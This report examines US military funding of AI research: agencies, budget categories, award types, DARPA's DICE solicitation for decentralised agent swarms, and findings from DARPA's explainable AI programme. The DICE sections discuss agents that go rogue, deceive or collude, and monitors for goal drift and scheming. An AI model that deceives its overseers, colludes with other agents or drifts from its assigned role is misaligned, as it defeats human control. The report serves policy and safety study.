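# Military funding of AI research and its effects on safety work

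## How defence agencies pay for AI research

Military funding of AI research is the money that defence and intelligence agencies pay to universities, companies and laboratories for work on artificial intelligence. In the United States the practice is about as old as the field. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a critical study of military calls for research proposals, describe the US Department of Defense as arguably the first major investor in AI, and it has stayed an important one while companies have come to dominate. (The department has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" covers both names.)

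Some of this money supports AI safety work (roughly, research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm). A researcher's obligations to the sponsor depend on which agency pays, which part of the budget the money comes from, and the kind of agreement.

### The sponsors

The best-known sponsor is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and the internet grew out of one of its early projects. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers choose a problem, publish a call for proposals (a "solicitation") and pay teams at universities and companies ("performers") to work on it. Programmes usually run in phases, with tests along the way.

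The armed services fund a great deal of university science through their own research offices: the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Many of their awards are small by DARPA's standards. In the Navy's scheme for early-career academics, for instance, 23 professors out of nearly 330 applicants will share about $17 million (Duffie, 2026, *2026 Young Investigators*). A typical grant is $750,000 over three years.

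IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. The government set it up in the 2000s under the Director of National Intelligence, outside the Pentagon's chain of command. It works much like DARPA, with a programme manager, a solicitation and competing outside teams.

The Pentagon is also adding new ways to fund universities. It has announced a Center for Defense Academic Research with two branches, according to a press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. One branch will bring university teams together on basic scientific problems, with industry and venture capital investors as observers. The other will pair academic teams with military laboratories to work on problems that matter to operational commands. The release also describes an agreement with the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds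 much of American academic science. One of the first projects the Pentagon and the foundation want to explore together is AI Forge, a $40 million project.

### From solicitation to renewal

The three service offices jointly run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which has paid teams that span several disciplines to do basic research since 1985. Its latest round is a good example of how a project is funded, because both the rules and the outcome are public.

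The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) was a solicitation covering 22 topics, from fungal networks to the evaluation of generative AI. One or more officials called "topic chiefs" oversaw the competition for each topic. Only US universities could receive the programme's funding, though companies and defence laboratories could take part without it.

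Applicants could first send a white paper of at most four pages, and the call strongly recommended doing so. The paper had to describe the research, the team, the cost and the potential impact on the Pentagon's capabilities. The topic chief, alone or with a panel, then encouraged or discouraged a full proposal, and occasionally suggested a different team.

The technical part of a full proposal could run to 25 pages. Government scientists judged the proposal on its scientific merit and its chance of advancing fundamental understanding. They also weighed its relevance to the Pentagon's mission, the investigators' qualifications, their facilities, their links with defence laboratories and industry, and the realism of the budget. Outside experts could advise, but only government staff could choose the winners. Proposals that passed on technical merit then went through a security review for ties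 between the researchers and China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

When the Pentagon announced the awards in October 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that reviewers had screened 451 white papers, asked for 74 full proposals and picked 20 teams. Between 4 and 5 per cent of the white papers therefore led to an award. The teams, spread over 57 institutions, will share $150 million over five years, or about $7.5 million each. The solicitation had estimated a total of $170 million and a start date of 1 May.

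Continued funding under a five-year award depends on progress and on what Congress appropriates. The Office of Naval Research tells applicants that they should typically expect two in-person project meetings a year, and usually a two- or three-day annual review of the whole programme. The services may also bring in peer reviewers and use their findings to help decide which basic research projects keep their funding. Some awards have a shorter initial term that can be extended. The Army's 2021 MURI grants, for example, ran for three years, with options for up to two more, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps Seven Teams for Multidisciplinary Science Research* (2021).

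One of the new awards shows how much freedom this arrangement can leave researchers. SOLIR ("Stochastic Ontology for Learning: Information Theory Meets Rule-Based Reasoning") is a five-year, $7.5 million project led by Salim El Rouayheb of Rutgers University, with partners at the University of Maryland, the University of Illinois Chicago, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Drexel University. According to Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, the team wants a mathematical basis for combining learning from data with reasoning from explicit rules. Systems that learn from data are good at finding patterns but can give unreliable answers that are hard to explain. People can inspect the reasoning of rule-based systems, but these handle uncertainty and missing information poorly.

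Maryland's part, worth up to $1.4 million, concerns ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Soheil Feizi's group will study how an AI system can find the concepts and rules that matter for a task, and how far it can compress them before losing information it needs for reasoning. The group will also study systems that must share this knowledge with each other over a poor connection or with little power. It plans to release open-source software and test it on autonomous systems and emergency response.

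All of this closely resembles a topic that the Army Research Office had included in the call, on shared ontologies for machine learning across many sensors and models. SOLIR is probably a response to that topic, though Ventsias does not name one. In the topic description, the office asked for a general framework and gave a non-exhaustive list of suggested research areas, but set no accuracy target or demonstration date.

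### Basic, applied and later research

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money into eight numbered categories, written 6.1, 6.2 and so on. The first four matter most here because they cover the path from an idea to a prototype, and because a project's category affects whether its results count as "fundamental research", which researchers ordinarily publish and share widely.

| Category | What the money pays for | Does it count as fundamental research? |
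|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Knowledge of how something works, with no particular product in view | Yes, at universities and companies alike |
| 6.2 Applied research | Useful materials, devices, systems or methods for a general military need | Yes on a university campus, otherwise no |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Building components and trying them out in experiments | No |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Testing prototypes in realistic conditions | No |

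The rules in the last column come from a 2010 Pentagon memorandum, which the Office of Naval Research summarises in its call. They make an exception for the rare applied project that is likely to reveal how a military system performs. The agency and the recipient of the funding can then write restrictions into their agreement, and the work no longer counts as fundamental research.

MURI grants come from the 6.1 budget category, which funds basic research, so proposals for applied work are ineligible. The official definition describes basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", but also places it in fields "related to long-term national security needs". People disagree about how much the word "basic" means under this definition, and Widder and colleagues are among those who doubt that it means much.

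Widder and colleagues, citing a Congressional Research Service count for 2022, report that the Pentagon accounted for 41.2 per cent of all federal spending on research and development. Less than a tenth of the Pentagon's share went to basic research (category 6.1) and applied research (category 6.2) combined. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, which put it at less than 2.5 per cent of military research and development. Most of the rest went to prototypes and to improving systems already in service.

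### Four kinds of agreement

The budget category determines what kind of work the money is for. The type of agreement, which officials call the legal instrument, sets how much the sponsor may take part in that work.

A grant is the loosest funding arrangement. Its main purpose is to support research for the public good, and the government does not receive goods or services for its own use in return. The government also does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and the recipient may not take a profit.

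A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant and the same ban on profit, but both sides expect government staff to be substantially involved, for instance by helping to plan experiments. In the 2026 MURI round, only the Army allowed for the possibility of cooperative agreements.

In practice, the two can look similar. The Office of Naval Research attributes MURI's success to "close management" by programme officers, who actively help guide the research. Nearly all of that management happens under grants.

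Under a procurement contract, the government specifies what it wants to buy and the performer must deliver it. Agencies normally use contracts for research that does not count as fundamental, and may require the performer to submit results for review before publication. They also normally use contracts for fundamental research in companies, so a contract does not by itself mean secrecy. DARPA used one to fund work on measuring whether autonomous military systems are ethically ready for use, as ASU News reported in *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

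Some contracts commit no money when they are signed, so their headline figures are best read as upper limits. In March 2026 the National Strategic Research Institute, the University of Nebraska's defence research centre, announced a $500 million agreement with US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence. It runs for five years, with an option for five more. According to the announcement, *University of Nebraska's NSRI awarded $500 million contract to accelerate warfighter-ready solutions* (2026), the agreement does not itself commit any funds. Government agencies will issue paid "task orders" for particular pieces of research as they need them, which gives them a say over each piece.

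The fourth instrument is the "other transaction", an agreement outside the ordinary rules for contracts and grants. Congress allowed it partly to draw in companies that find those rules too burdensome. The two sides negotiate the terms case by case, including who owns the results and what the sponsor may inspect. An other transaction can therefore be nearly as loose as a grant or as tight as a contract, and only reading the agreement will show which. Many are for prototypes. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the performer completed it successfully, the Pentagon can usually order production directly from the same performer.

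### Paying for research and buying a product

That last feature blurs the line between funding research and buying a finished AI service. When an agency funds research, nobody yet knows whether the idea will work, and the agency influences the research mainly by choosing the questions. The supplier of a finished service has already designed and trained the system, usually for other customers as well, so the agency bargains with it over price, performance and permitted uses.

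The Pentagon runs separate programmes for buying technology. One of them, APFIT, helps move new technology from finished development projects to troops. It has awarded more than $2 billion since its launch, according to *Pentagon Makes Final FY26 Selections Under APFIT Program* (Edwards, 2026), and its July 2026 round was the first to include awards for software alone. These awards are not research funding, and neither are purchases of commercial AI models from the large laboratories, even when they are made through an other transaction agreement for a "prototype".

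### How much money

For 2024, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation, according to department budget documents cited by Widder and colleagues. That figure is now two budgets old, and it covers everything from university mathematics to the testing of fielded systems. The 2024 budget set aside $347.3 million for MURI and the other university research initiatives, Inside Higher Ed reported early that year, but that sum covers all the sciences. The two figures overlap only in part, and neither measures how much academic AI research the Pentagon supports.

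MURI has shrunk recently. It gave $185 million to 26 teams in 2020, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards*, and $220 million to 31 teams in 2023. The 2026 total is $150 million, about a third less than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. Only part of that money is for AI. At least four of the 22 topics in the 2026 call were directly about AI, and the others covered subjects such as ocean currents, magnetism, polymers and the upper atmosphere.

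The money is also spread unevenly, which national totals don't show. Carnegie Mellon University, one of the leading American centres for AI, got 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon in 2023, and Widder and colleagues rank it third among all universities for such funding. It also runs the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre, under a five-year contract worth $2.7 billion.

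### What counts as AI safety work

In its narrower sense, "AI safety" is about advanced AI systems that might pursue goals their makers never intended or escape human control. The central problem is alignment, which means getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people want.

This report uses "AI safety work" in the wider sense, to mean any research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whatever the cause. That includes alignment, as well as robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unfamiliar or an adversary has tampered with them. It also includes interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model and why it gives the answers it does, and evaluation, which tests what a system can do and how it behaves, ideally before anyone relies on it. This definition leaves open whose harm counts, which is awkward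 when the system is part of a weapon.

SOLIR is safety work only in the wider sense, because it aims at more reliable and explainable reasoning and is not specifically about AI systems escaping control. The generative AI topic in the same MURI call comes closer to the narrower sense. The Office of Naval Research asked for ways to evaluate any trained generative model quickly and then monitor it for undesirable behaviour, including signs of tampering. The topic description also includes a concern familiar from the alignment literature, that people may soon be unable to follow what these models produce, yet leaving the models to check themselves might create "an AI Frankenstein". In another topic, the Air Force sought mathematical ways to build ethical principles into learning systems.

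Both descriptions are evidence of what the sponsors wanted in 2025, but not that anyone is now doing the work. There were 22 topics and only 20 teams, so at least two topics must have gone without an award.

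## Deliverables, metrics and the power to stop funding

The Army topic that SOLIR resembles had no accuracy target or demonstration date, though DARPA programmes normally have both. Before paying anyone, DARPA officials write down what the teams must build, how well it must work and by what month, and who will test it.

### The Heilmeier questions

The practice owes a good deal to George Heilmeier, an engineer who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He drew up eight questions to put to any proposed programme, and according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, a page on its website, the agency still relies on them every time. In paraphrase, they are:

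1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Any sensible funder would ask most of these questions. The one about exams probably affects researchers most, because its answer becomes targets and test dates. Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA programme manager, regards the list as a "useful conversation starter" rather than a rulebook, according to The Learning Agency, an education research organisation.

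The question about risks is vague. A programme manager could answer it by discussing the chance that the technology won't work, or what might happen if an adversary copied it. ARPA-H (2024), the US government's health research agency, uses the same eight questions and adds two. One is about equitable access, and the other is about how people might misuse or misperceive the programme and how the agency could prevent that. DARPA's published list has no such question, though a manager could raise misuse under "risks".

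### DICE

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is a solicitation for research on large groups of AI agents that coordinate without a central controller. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, typically using a large language model to reason. Developers today usually coordinate multiple agents through a central planner. DARPA regards the planner as a bottleneck and a single point of failure, particularly in combat, where communications may break down. It wants agents that can divide a mission among themselves, reorganise when some fail, and remain under human control.

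DARPA's DICE programme has an openly military purpose. On the programme page, the agency predicts conflicts "at machine speed" and hopes for a battlefield advantage and less risk to troops. The solicitation also mentions disaster response and scientific discovery as problems of the same general kind.

Much of DICE overlaps with AI safety work. DARPA is concerned about agents that "go rogue" by acquiring goals at odds with the mission, agents that deceive or collude with each other, and groups of agents that drift from their instructions without an attacker's involvement. It cites interpretability research as one reason to think these problems are now tractable.

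DARPA divided the work into coordination between agents, control of each agent, and testing. Teams that propose to work on coordination must also cover control in the same proposal. Together these teams build an "adaptor", software that attaches to each agent. A separate team supplies the agents and the simulated world for testing the adaptors. No organisation that DARPA picks for testing may also work on an adaptor.

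The programme lasts 36 months, in phases of 9, 15 and 12. Before the call opened, the programme manager presented the targets to prospective applicants. Jha (2026), in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, gave these figures:

| | Phase 1: decentralisation | Phase 2: robustness | Phase 3: scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
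| Number of agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents during a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Agents that fail or turn hostile | 20%, harmless failures | 20%, including deception | 33% |
| Growth in messages needed to recover, for N agents | N² | N log N | N |
| Reasoning steps for which an agent keeps to its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The number of messages per agent is ten in every phase. The phases differ in the size of the group, how hostile its surroundings are, and how efficiently it must recover from damage. The recovery row gives rates of growth rather than actual counts. If N² were a count, 500 agents would send 250,000 messages, fifty times the total for the whole mission. DARPA calls all these figures "notional" and expects the testing team to adapt them to particular scenarios, but it confirmed in *Decentralized Artificial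 Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), a set of replies to applicants, that it will use the listed numbers of agents in formal evaluations.

The contests begin in month 8, when each team's agents compete against a conventional, centrally controlled system built by the testing team. The teams then play each other in months 13, 16 and 19. Another round in month 23 decides which teams stay in the programme. DARPA calls this "down-selection" and expects several teams to remain. Those teams enter a public leaderboard evaluation in month 30 and a last contest in month 35, using scenarios that the testing team finalises in month 34 and doesn't show them beforehand.

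All the work happens in simulation, because DARPA has ruled out experiments with physical robots and won't pay for robot hardware. But the scenarios must be relevant to the Pentagon, and DARPA's most detailed example is planning a war, from acquiring raw materials and running factories to fighting battles and assessing the damage.

### What a team must hand over

The coordination work has to produce algorithms and working code. DARPA wants the control work to produce tools that detect when an agent departs from its role, ways of measuring whether agents are still aligned with the mission, and controllers that correct agents while they run. Both must also produce lecture notes or slides for teaching the new research. The testing team must deliver scenarios, metrics, the centrally controlled system used for comparison in the first phase, and a platform that it will release to the public.

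Teams submit working prototypes for evaluation at the end of each phase. They also write quarterly reports, prepare slides for seven programme meetings and talk to DARPA every two weeks, which adds up to nearly 80 calls over three years. Applicants must divide their plan into tasks for each fiscal year, with no more than two organisations responsible for any one task. DARPA told an applicant with a larger team that this limit was meant to keep responsibility and accountability clear.

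The intellectual property terms are quite open. DARPA expects teams to publish most of their research and release most of their code under an open-source licence, and anyone who doesn't plan to must explain why. However, some awards will require permission before publication, and some later scenarios will involve restricted information. The government also keeps "government purpose rights" in every deliverable, which let it and its contractors use the work for the government's own purposes. A team that builds a detector because it cares about safety therefore can't choose which military projects adopt it.

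DARPA judges proposals on five criteria, in descending order of importance:

- scientific and technical merit;
- the team's qualifications;
- the contribution to DARPA's mission;
- plans for getting the technology into use;
- a realistic budget.

Technical merit includes clearly defined deliverables and a schedule that "aggressively pursues" the metrics. For technology transition, applicants must show that they can pass the work on to researchers, industry or the armed forces in a way that enhances US defence. DARPA also excludes research that mainly makes small improvements to existing practice.

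Applicants can ask for a procurement contract, a cooperative agreement or one of two kinds of other transaction, but not a plain grant. A government contracting officer makes the final choice of award type. DARPA has declined to say how much money is available.

### Ways of ending an award

Down-selection is the most visible way to lose funding in DICE. A team may meet its obligations and still have to leave because other teams did better in the month 23 contest.

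DARPA can also stop funding in other ways. In its general terms for applicants, it reserves the right to fund a project in increments, with options for more work at the end of a phase, and to accept only part of a proposal. Under its template *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), the government alone decides whether to take up the option for a second phase, and either side may end the agreement early after reasonably determining that the programme "will not produce beneficial results". Another DARPA template requires consultation before either side gives notice and places both under a duty of good faith to each other.

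Payment can also depend on progress. Under one of the templates, DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone the performer accomplishes, on a schedule the parties can revise. DARPA tells applicants that the final terms will vary by award, and applicants may propose changes if they give reasons. A university worried about a clause should therefore raise it at the proposal stage, before its researchers hire staff in expectation of the money.

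### Four invented proposals

Four imaginary proposals show how these terms would affect different kinds of safety research.

Suppose a university group wants to know how many members of a team of 50 agents an adversary must corrupt before the whole team fails. The subject fits DICE very well because DARPA asks applicants working on coordination for this sort of limit and makes recovery from compromised agents one of the main measures of success.

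The group only wants to run a test, but an adaptor team has to build a working coordination and control system. A testing team has to build the entire platform, which must grow to 100,000 agents and include scenarios, scoring and a competing system. The testing team also has to show that it can protect restricted information. When one applicant asked whether the use case could be something like a local electricity grid, with only an indirect connection to defence, DARPA replied that it must be relevant to the Pentagon.

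The group would also find little demand for new methods of attack, because the testing team can simulate a compromised agent by instructing it to misbehave. The proposal's subject fits the clauses on resilience, but it does not qualify as a stand-alone project because a bid must cover a whole technical area. The group's realistic option is to join a larger testing bid and contribute the measurements.

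Another group proposes an interpretability tool that examines a model's internal activity for signs that an agent has begun to pursue a different goal. This is the solicitation's clearest opportunity for safety research, because DARPA invites monitors for "role drift, goal drift, or mission misalignment" and lists drift detectors among the deliverables.

The control methods must handle both proprietary models, whose internals researchers cannot access, and models they can inspect. A tool that only reads internal activity would not work on the proprietary models, so the group would need another method for those, perhaps based on an agent's memory and use of tools. It would also have to build a controller that acts on the detector's output, and find partners to do the coordination work. DARPA considers itself "highly unlikely" to fund one half of a joint proposal without the other.

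One applicant asked whether teams could adapt models to control scheming and strategic deception and to make the models easier to observe. DARPA replied, as it did to more than a dozen other questions, that it encourages diverse approaches that meet the programme's objectives. It added that the methods must work with the agents supplied, and elsewhere in its replies it described the underlying models as fixed. That seems to rule out retraining the models but not monitoring them.

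The group might also have to give up on helping people understand why a model did what it did, which is the aim of much interpretability research. Agents in DICE are supposed to carry on without continuous human intervention once they have their mission, and none of the published targets measures human understanding. A clear explanation that arrives after the mission would not help a team in the contests unless it also helped the agents perform better.

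A philosopher and two computer scientists want to do an open-ended conceptual study of what "under control" could mean for a group in which no single agent knows the whole plan. They expect to write papers, but don't yet know which question will matter.

DARPA is open to theory. It says DICE starts out as a "fundamental science program", and it asks applicants how to define role coherence and mission alignment mathematically. One applicant's agents would coordinate without sending messages, which the existing metric didn't fit, so DARPA told the applicant to propose a suitable way of counting interactions. Someone with good conceptual ideas could influence the programme by shaping its definitions.

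But the study as planned would almost certainly fail. Proposals must address every part of a technical area that is needed to reach the metrics, and reviewers look for defined tasks and deliverables. When an applicant asked about purely theoretical research on emergent behaviour, DARPA again encouraged diverse approaches but added that proposals should tackle all the key challenges. DARPA also already has a working answer to the study's main question. It told another applicant that "controlled" is about keeping agents aligned with the mission and coherent in their roles "within certain bounds". The three researchers might well conclude that this definition is wrong, but they would have to do that work in whatever time they had left from building an adaptor that satisfies it.

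**This study may conclude that the system should not be built.** The team would examine whether anyone can keep 100,000 military agents under meaningful human control. It promises an honest recommendation for or against building such a system.

Some of the necessary evidence would come from DICE anyway. The first phase tests whether decentralised agents outperform centrally controlled ones, and applicants must discuss the limits of their methods. DARPA also asks the testing team whether each scenario is a good target for decentralised AI, and expects central control to suit some scenarios better. A researcher could therefore report within the programme that decentralised agents are the wrong choice for a particular job.

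The programme does not provide for a recommendation against using the technology. An adaptor team has to deliver an adaptor, and a testing team has to explain why its scenarios need decentralised agents. The criteria on DARPA's mission and on technology transition both rest on the assumption that the work will lead to something useful for national defence. A warning could arguably meet the first, since DARPA's mission includes preventing technological surprise, but it is hard to see how a recommendation against using the technology could come with a credible plan for putting it to use.

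No clause explicitly forbids the study, but DARPA had already decided to pursue this technology when it invited proposals. Officials would have considered who cares, what success would change and what the risks are when they made that decision. One solicitation can't rule out that the Pentagon commissions a sceptical review elsewhere.

### Negative results, new questions and more time

Researchers often discover that their idea doesn't work, that they asked the wrong question, or that the answer will take longer than they thought. All three are harder to deal with under DICE than in ordinary academic research, though to different degrees.

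In most cases a team can still publish a negative result, since DARPA expects open papers and code. Showing that a rival's method collapses under deception probably gives the team an advantage, but showing the same about its own method gives DARPA a reason to stop its funding in month 23. Under a fixed-payment agreement, much would also depend on how the milestones are worded. A team could meet the milestone "Test the controller over 1,000 steps and report the results" even if the controller failed, but it could not meet "Keep agents in their roles for 1,000 steps" unless the controller worked.

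The case in which every team does badly is more awkward. DARPA says that the first phase "will establish" the advantage of decentralisation, which is an odd way to describe an experiment that might show the opposite. The solicitation has no rule for what happens if the centrally controlled system wins in month 8. DARPA could stop, since it can generally fund work in increments. But it plans to drop the comparison after the first phase and have the teams play each other, which will produce a winner even if the centrally controlled system would have beaten all of them. The numerical targets offer some protection, because a team can win its matches and still miss them, but they don't measure whether decentralisation was worth it.

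Researchers can change the question within limits. The metrics can be revised, and so can milestone schedules under at least one of the model agreements. The testing team is explicitly told to refine the measures for its scenarios. A single adaptor team has less freedom, because everyone will use a common interface and face the same tests. Suppose its researchers find in month 12 that agents rarely drift from their roles but often misunderstand the mission from the beginning. They could argue for a new metric, but they would risk their place if they simply stopped working on drift and spent a year on misunderstanding, as they might under a grant.

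Extra time is the hardest thing for a team to get. DICE can't easily delay the month 23 contest for one team, and nothing in the schedule lets a team skip it and join the next phase later. Under the model prototype agreement, either party can end the work early, but only the government can exercise the option to continue. A result that takes four years is worth very little to a DICE team unless some useful part of it is ready before the two-year mark.

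All of this describes the written terms. DARPA told applicants to budget for a start on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know how strictly its officials will apply the terms. Programme managers and performers who speak every two weeks may well settle a lot informally.

### The case for strict terms

These terms have advantages, some especially valuable for safety research. A group that tests its own monitoring tool can unintentionally choose the cases in which the tool works. In DICE, a separate organisation builds the test. It can't enter the competition, its platform must be public, and the final scenarios stay hidden until the teams have finished their work. The first phase also includes a serious comparison with existing technology, whereas many academic papers compare a new method with something much weaker. The adaptor teams receive the competing system two months before the evaluation,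 and the testing team may keep improving it until the last moment.

Numerical targets force people to be specific. The claim that agents "remain under control" is nearly impossible to disprove, but outsiders who have the platform can check whether the agents kept to their roles for 10,000 steps while an adversary fed them false information. Deadlines also free up money that would otherwise go to an approach that has stopped making progress, and they give researchers a date by which they have to stop refining a method and find out whether it works.

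The benefit depends on measuring the right thing, however, and one of DARPA's suggested measures illustrates how that can go wrong. It starts from a standard way of dividing up a model's error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes unpredictably between attempts. DARPA suggests measuring an agent's incoherence as variance divided by total error. An agent with a squared bias of 0.90 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 1.00 and an incoherence of 0.10. An agent with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 has a total error of only 0.10, but an incoherence of 0.90. The first agent scores much better on this measure despite making ten times as much error, because it makes nearly the same mistake every time.

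DARPA intends the ratio to separate coherence from accuracy. It also measures mission success, which should expose an agent that is consistently bad at its job. But an agent could do well on both coherence and mission success while consistently making a mistake that the simulation doesn't penalise, such as disregarding harm to civilians in a scenario that has no civilians. The scores can reflect that harm only if someone has included it in the test.

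Competition may also discourage caution. An agent can meet DARPA's targets for resisting attack by detecting suspicious information and declining to act on it, but DARPA adds that strong proposals can keep agents in their roles without abstaining. In a match against another team, an agent that pauses whenever something looks wrong may lose to one that carries on. This will depend on the scenarios, and a good testing team could penalize recklessness.

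### How a looser grant compares

A five-year MURI grant, which has no head-to-head contests, would suit some of the invented proposals much better. The conceptual study might do well there if its subject matched one of the year's topics. The robustness test could fit the Office of Naval Research's topic on evaluating generative AI, and the group wouldn't have to build a world for 100,000 agents to run it. The interpretability researchers could spend several years on models whose internals they can inspect instead of proprietary ones.

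The study that may advise against building the system still has a problem, for almost the opposite reason. The Pentagon defines basic research as having no specific product in view, but a verdict on whether to build a particular system concerns a specific product. The researchers could avoid this by proposing to study the limits of human control over large groups of agents in general. They would then have to leave the recommendation out of the proposal, but under the definition they could still draw that conclusion in a paper.

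Grants also restrict researchers, because officials choose the topics and reject most applicants. Once a team has its grant, nobody has to build an independent test of its claims. Annual reviewers can ask hard questions, but they mostly see what the researchers choose to present, so a method that works only when its inventors use it can keep its funding for years. DICE would probably expose that method in month 8, but it would also be poorly suited to an idea that only starts to work in year four.

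## Which safety work the military funds, and what it means by alignment

DICE has not started, so its terms show only what DARPA wants from safety researchers. Results are available from DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, because its teams published their experiments, including some that went badly. Those teams worked mainly on image recognition and game-playing agents, before developers built general-purpose agents on large language models.

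### The explainable AI programme

By the mid-2010s deep neural networks were beating older methods at many tasks, but even their developers often couldn't say why a network had given a particular answer. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), written by the programme's manager and the leader of its evaluation team, describes two military users who would need such explanations. One is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out suspicious activity in large amounts of data and raises many false alarms. The other is an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

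DARPA wanted systems that could give reasons for a decision, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in the future. The explanations were for the person relying on the system, who might know nothing about AI. This is why DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" and funded research on the psychology of explanation.

Universities led seven of the eleven teams that built systems, and companies and research institutes led the other four. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied how people make sense of explanations, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

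The developers took three broad approaches:

- They changed a neural network so that people could recognise the features it used. Raytheon BBN matched parts of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could justify calling an object a bicycle.
- They used models with a structure that people can read, such as decision trees.
- They treated the finished system as a black box, varied its inputs, and fitted a simpler model to its responses.

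DARPA expected a trade-off, since the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain. It hoped to give later developers a range of designs to choose from.

The evaluation plan was unusually thorough. Researchers would measure how satisfied users were with an explanation, how well they understood the system and did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Users would work under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system giving none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

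Comparing all four separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the new model. Suppose users make 60 per cent of decisions correctly with the ordinary system, 66 per cent with the new system when it gives no explanation, and 70 per cent when it does. Explanations account for four of the ten percentage points gained, but comparing just the first and last figures would attribute all ten to them.

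When Gunning and Aha wrote, the teams had finished the first of four years, and the two managers claimed only that the approaches deserved further work. The final deliverable was to be a library of software tools, according to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the user studies found

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University began by asking which kind of explanation works best. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes their experiment, in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and had to choose which of four areas to attack. Some participants saw a map of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone tried to predict 14 of the agent's decisions and then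 wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

Only the participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw none. The reward bars helped more with prediction than the maps did. In every group, though, success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

The team suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of its world. So they built another agent that predicted the consequences of its actions before choosing one, and showed users the tree of possibilities it had considered. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw this tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw a version without the look-ahead made 20. This suggests that the first group used the explanations more, but the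 groups were very small, and the result doesn't establish that those who saw the tree understood the agent better.

The team's clearest success came from the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s. Soldiers compare what should have happened with what did happen, ask why, and decide what to change. Dodge and colleagues adapted this for people assessing an AI agent. Users had to predict the agent's next move before they saw it, then describe what it did, explain why, and record what they had learned.

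The researchers tested the procedure on users who knew strategy games but not AI. All of them had the same explanations and looked for ten flaws in an agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others. More reports could mean more false alarms, so the researchers also measured recall (the share of the ten flaws that a person found) and precision (the share of that person's reports that described real flaws). The procedure significantly improved both. The flaws had arisen in training rather than being planted by researchers, which makes the result more relevant to real systems.

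A team led by the company Charles River Analytics had more trouble. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge its pursuers cleverly. The researchers wanted to generate explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", and to check them by asking what the agent would have done if the enemy had not been there.

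The explanations made no sense, and the team spent a long time debugging its own software before suspecting the agent. When the researchers removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already covered, the agent's score collapsed. The team compared the agent to an actor following a script. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy that anyone could explain.

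This was a valuable safety result, though not the one the team wanted. Anyone who judged the agent by its normal score would have thought it competent, and a plausible but invented explanation of its behaviour would have made that mistake worse. In follow-up experiments, brittleness varied with the training method. In a game with many variants, one common method succeeded on 90 per cent of new variants after training on 10,000, and the method the team had first used succeeded on 80 per cent.

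For its main user study, the Charles River team switched to a small battle in the game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI agent. The researchers planted failures in the agent that made it do badly in about a third of the attacks. One agent, for example, stopped shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

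After studying the explanations, participants understood the agent better and scored higher. They learned when to leave it switched off, and some learned to lure enemies away from the area where it failed. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

The conditions were favourable, however. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the agent because they had put the fault there, and they led participants through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them because no human would fail that way. Others decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible, or credited the agent with elaborate tactics when it was following a simple rule to attack the nearest enemy.

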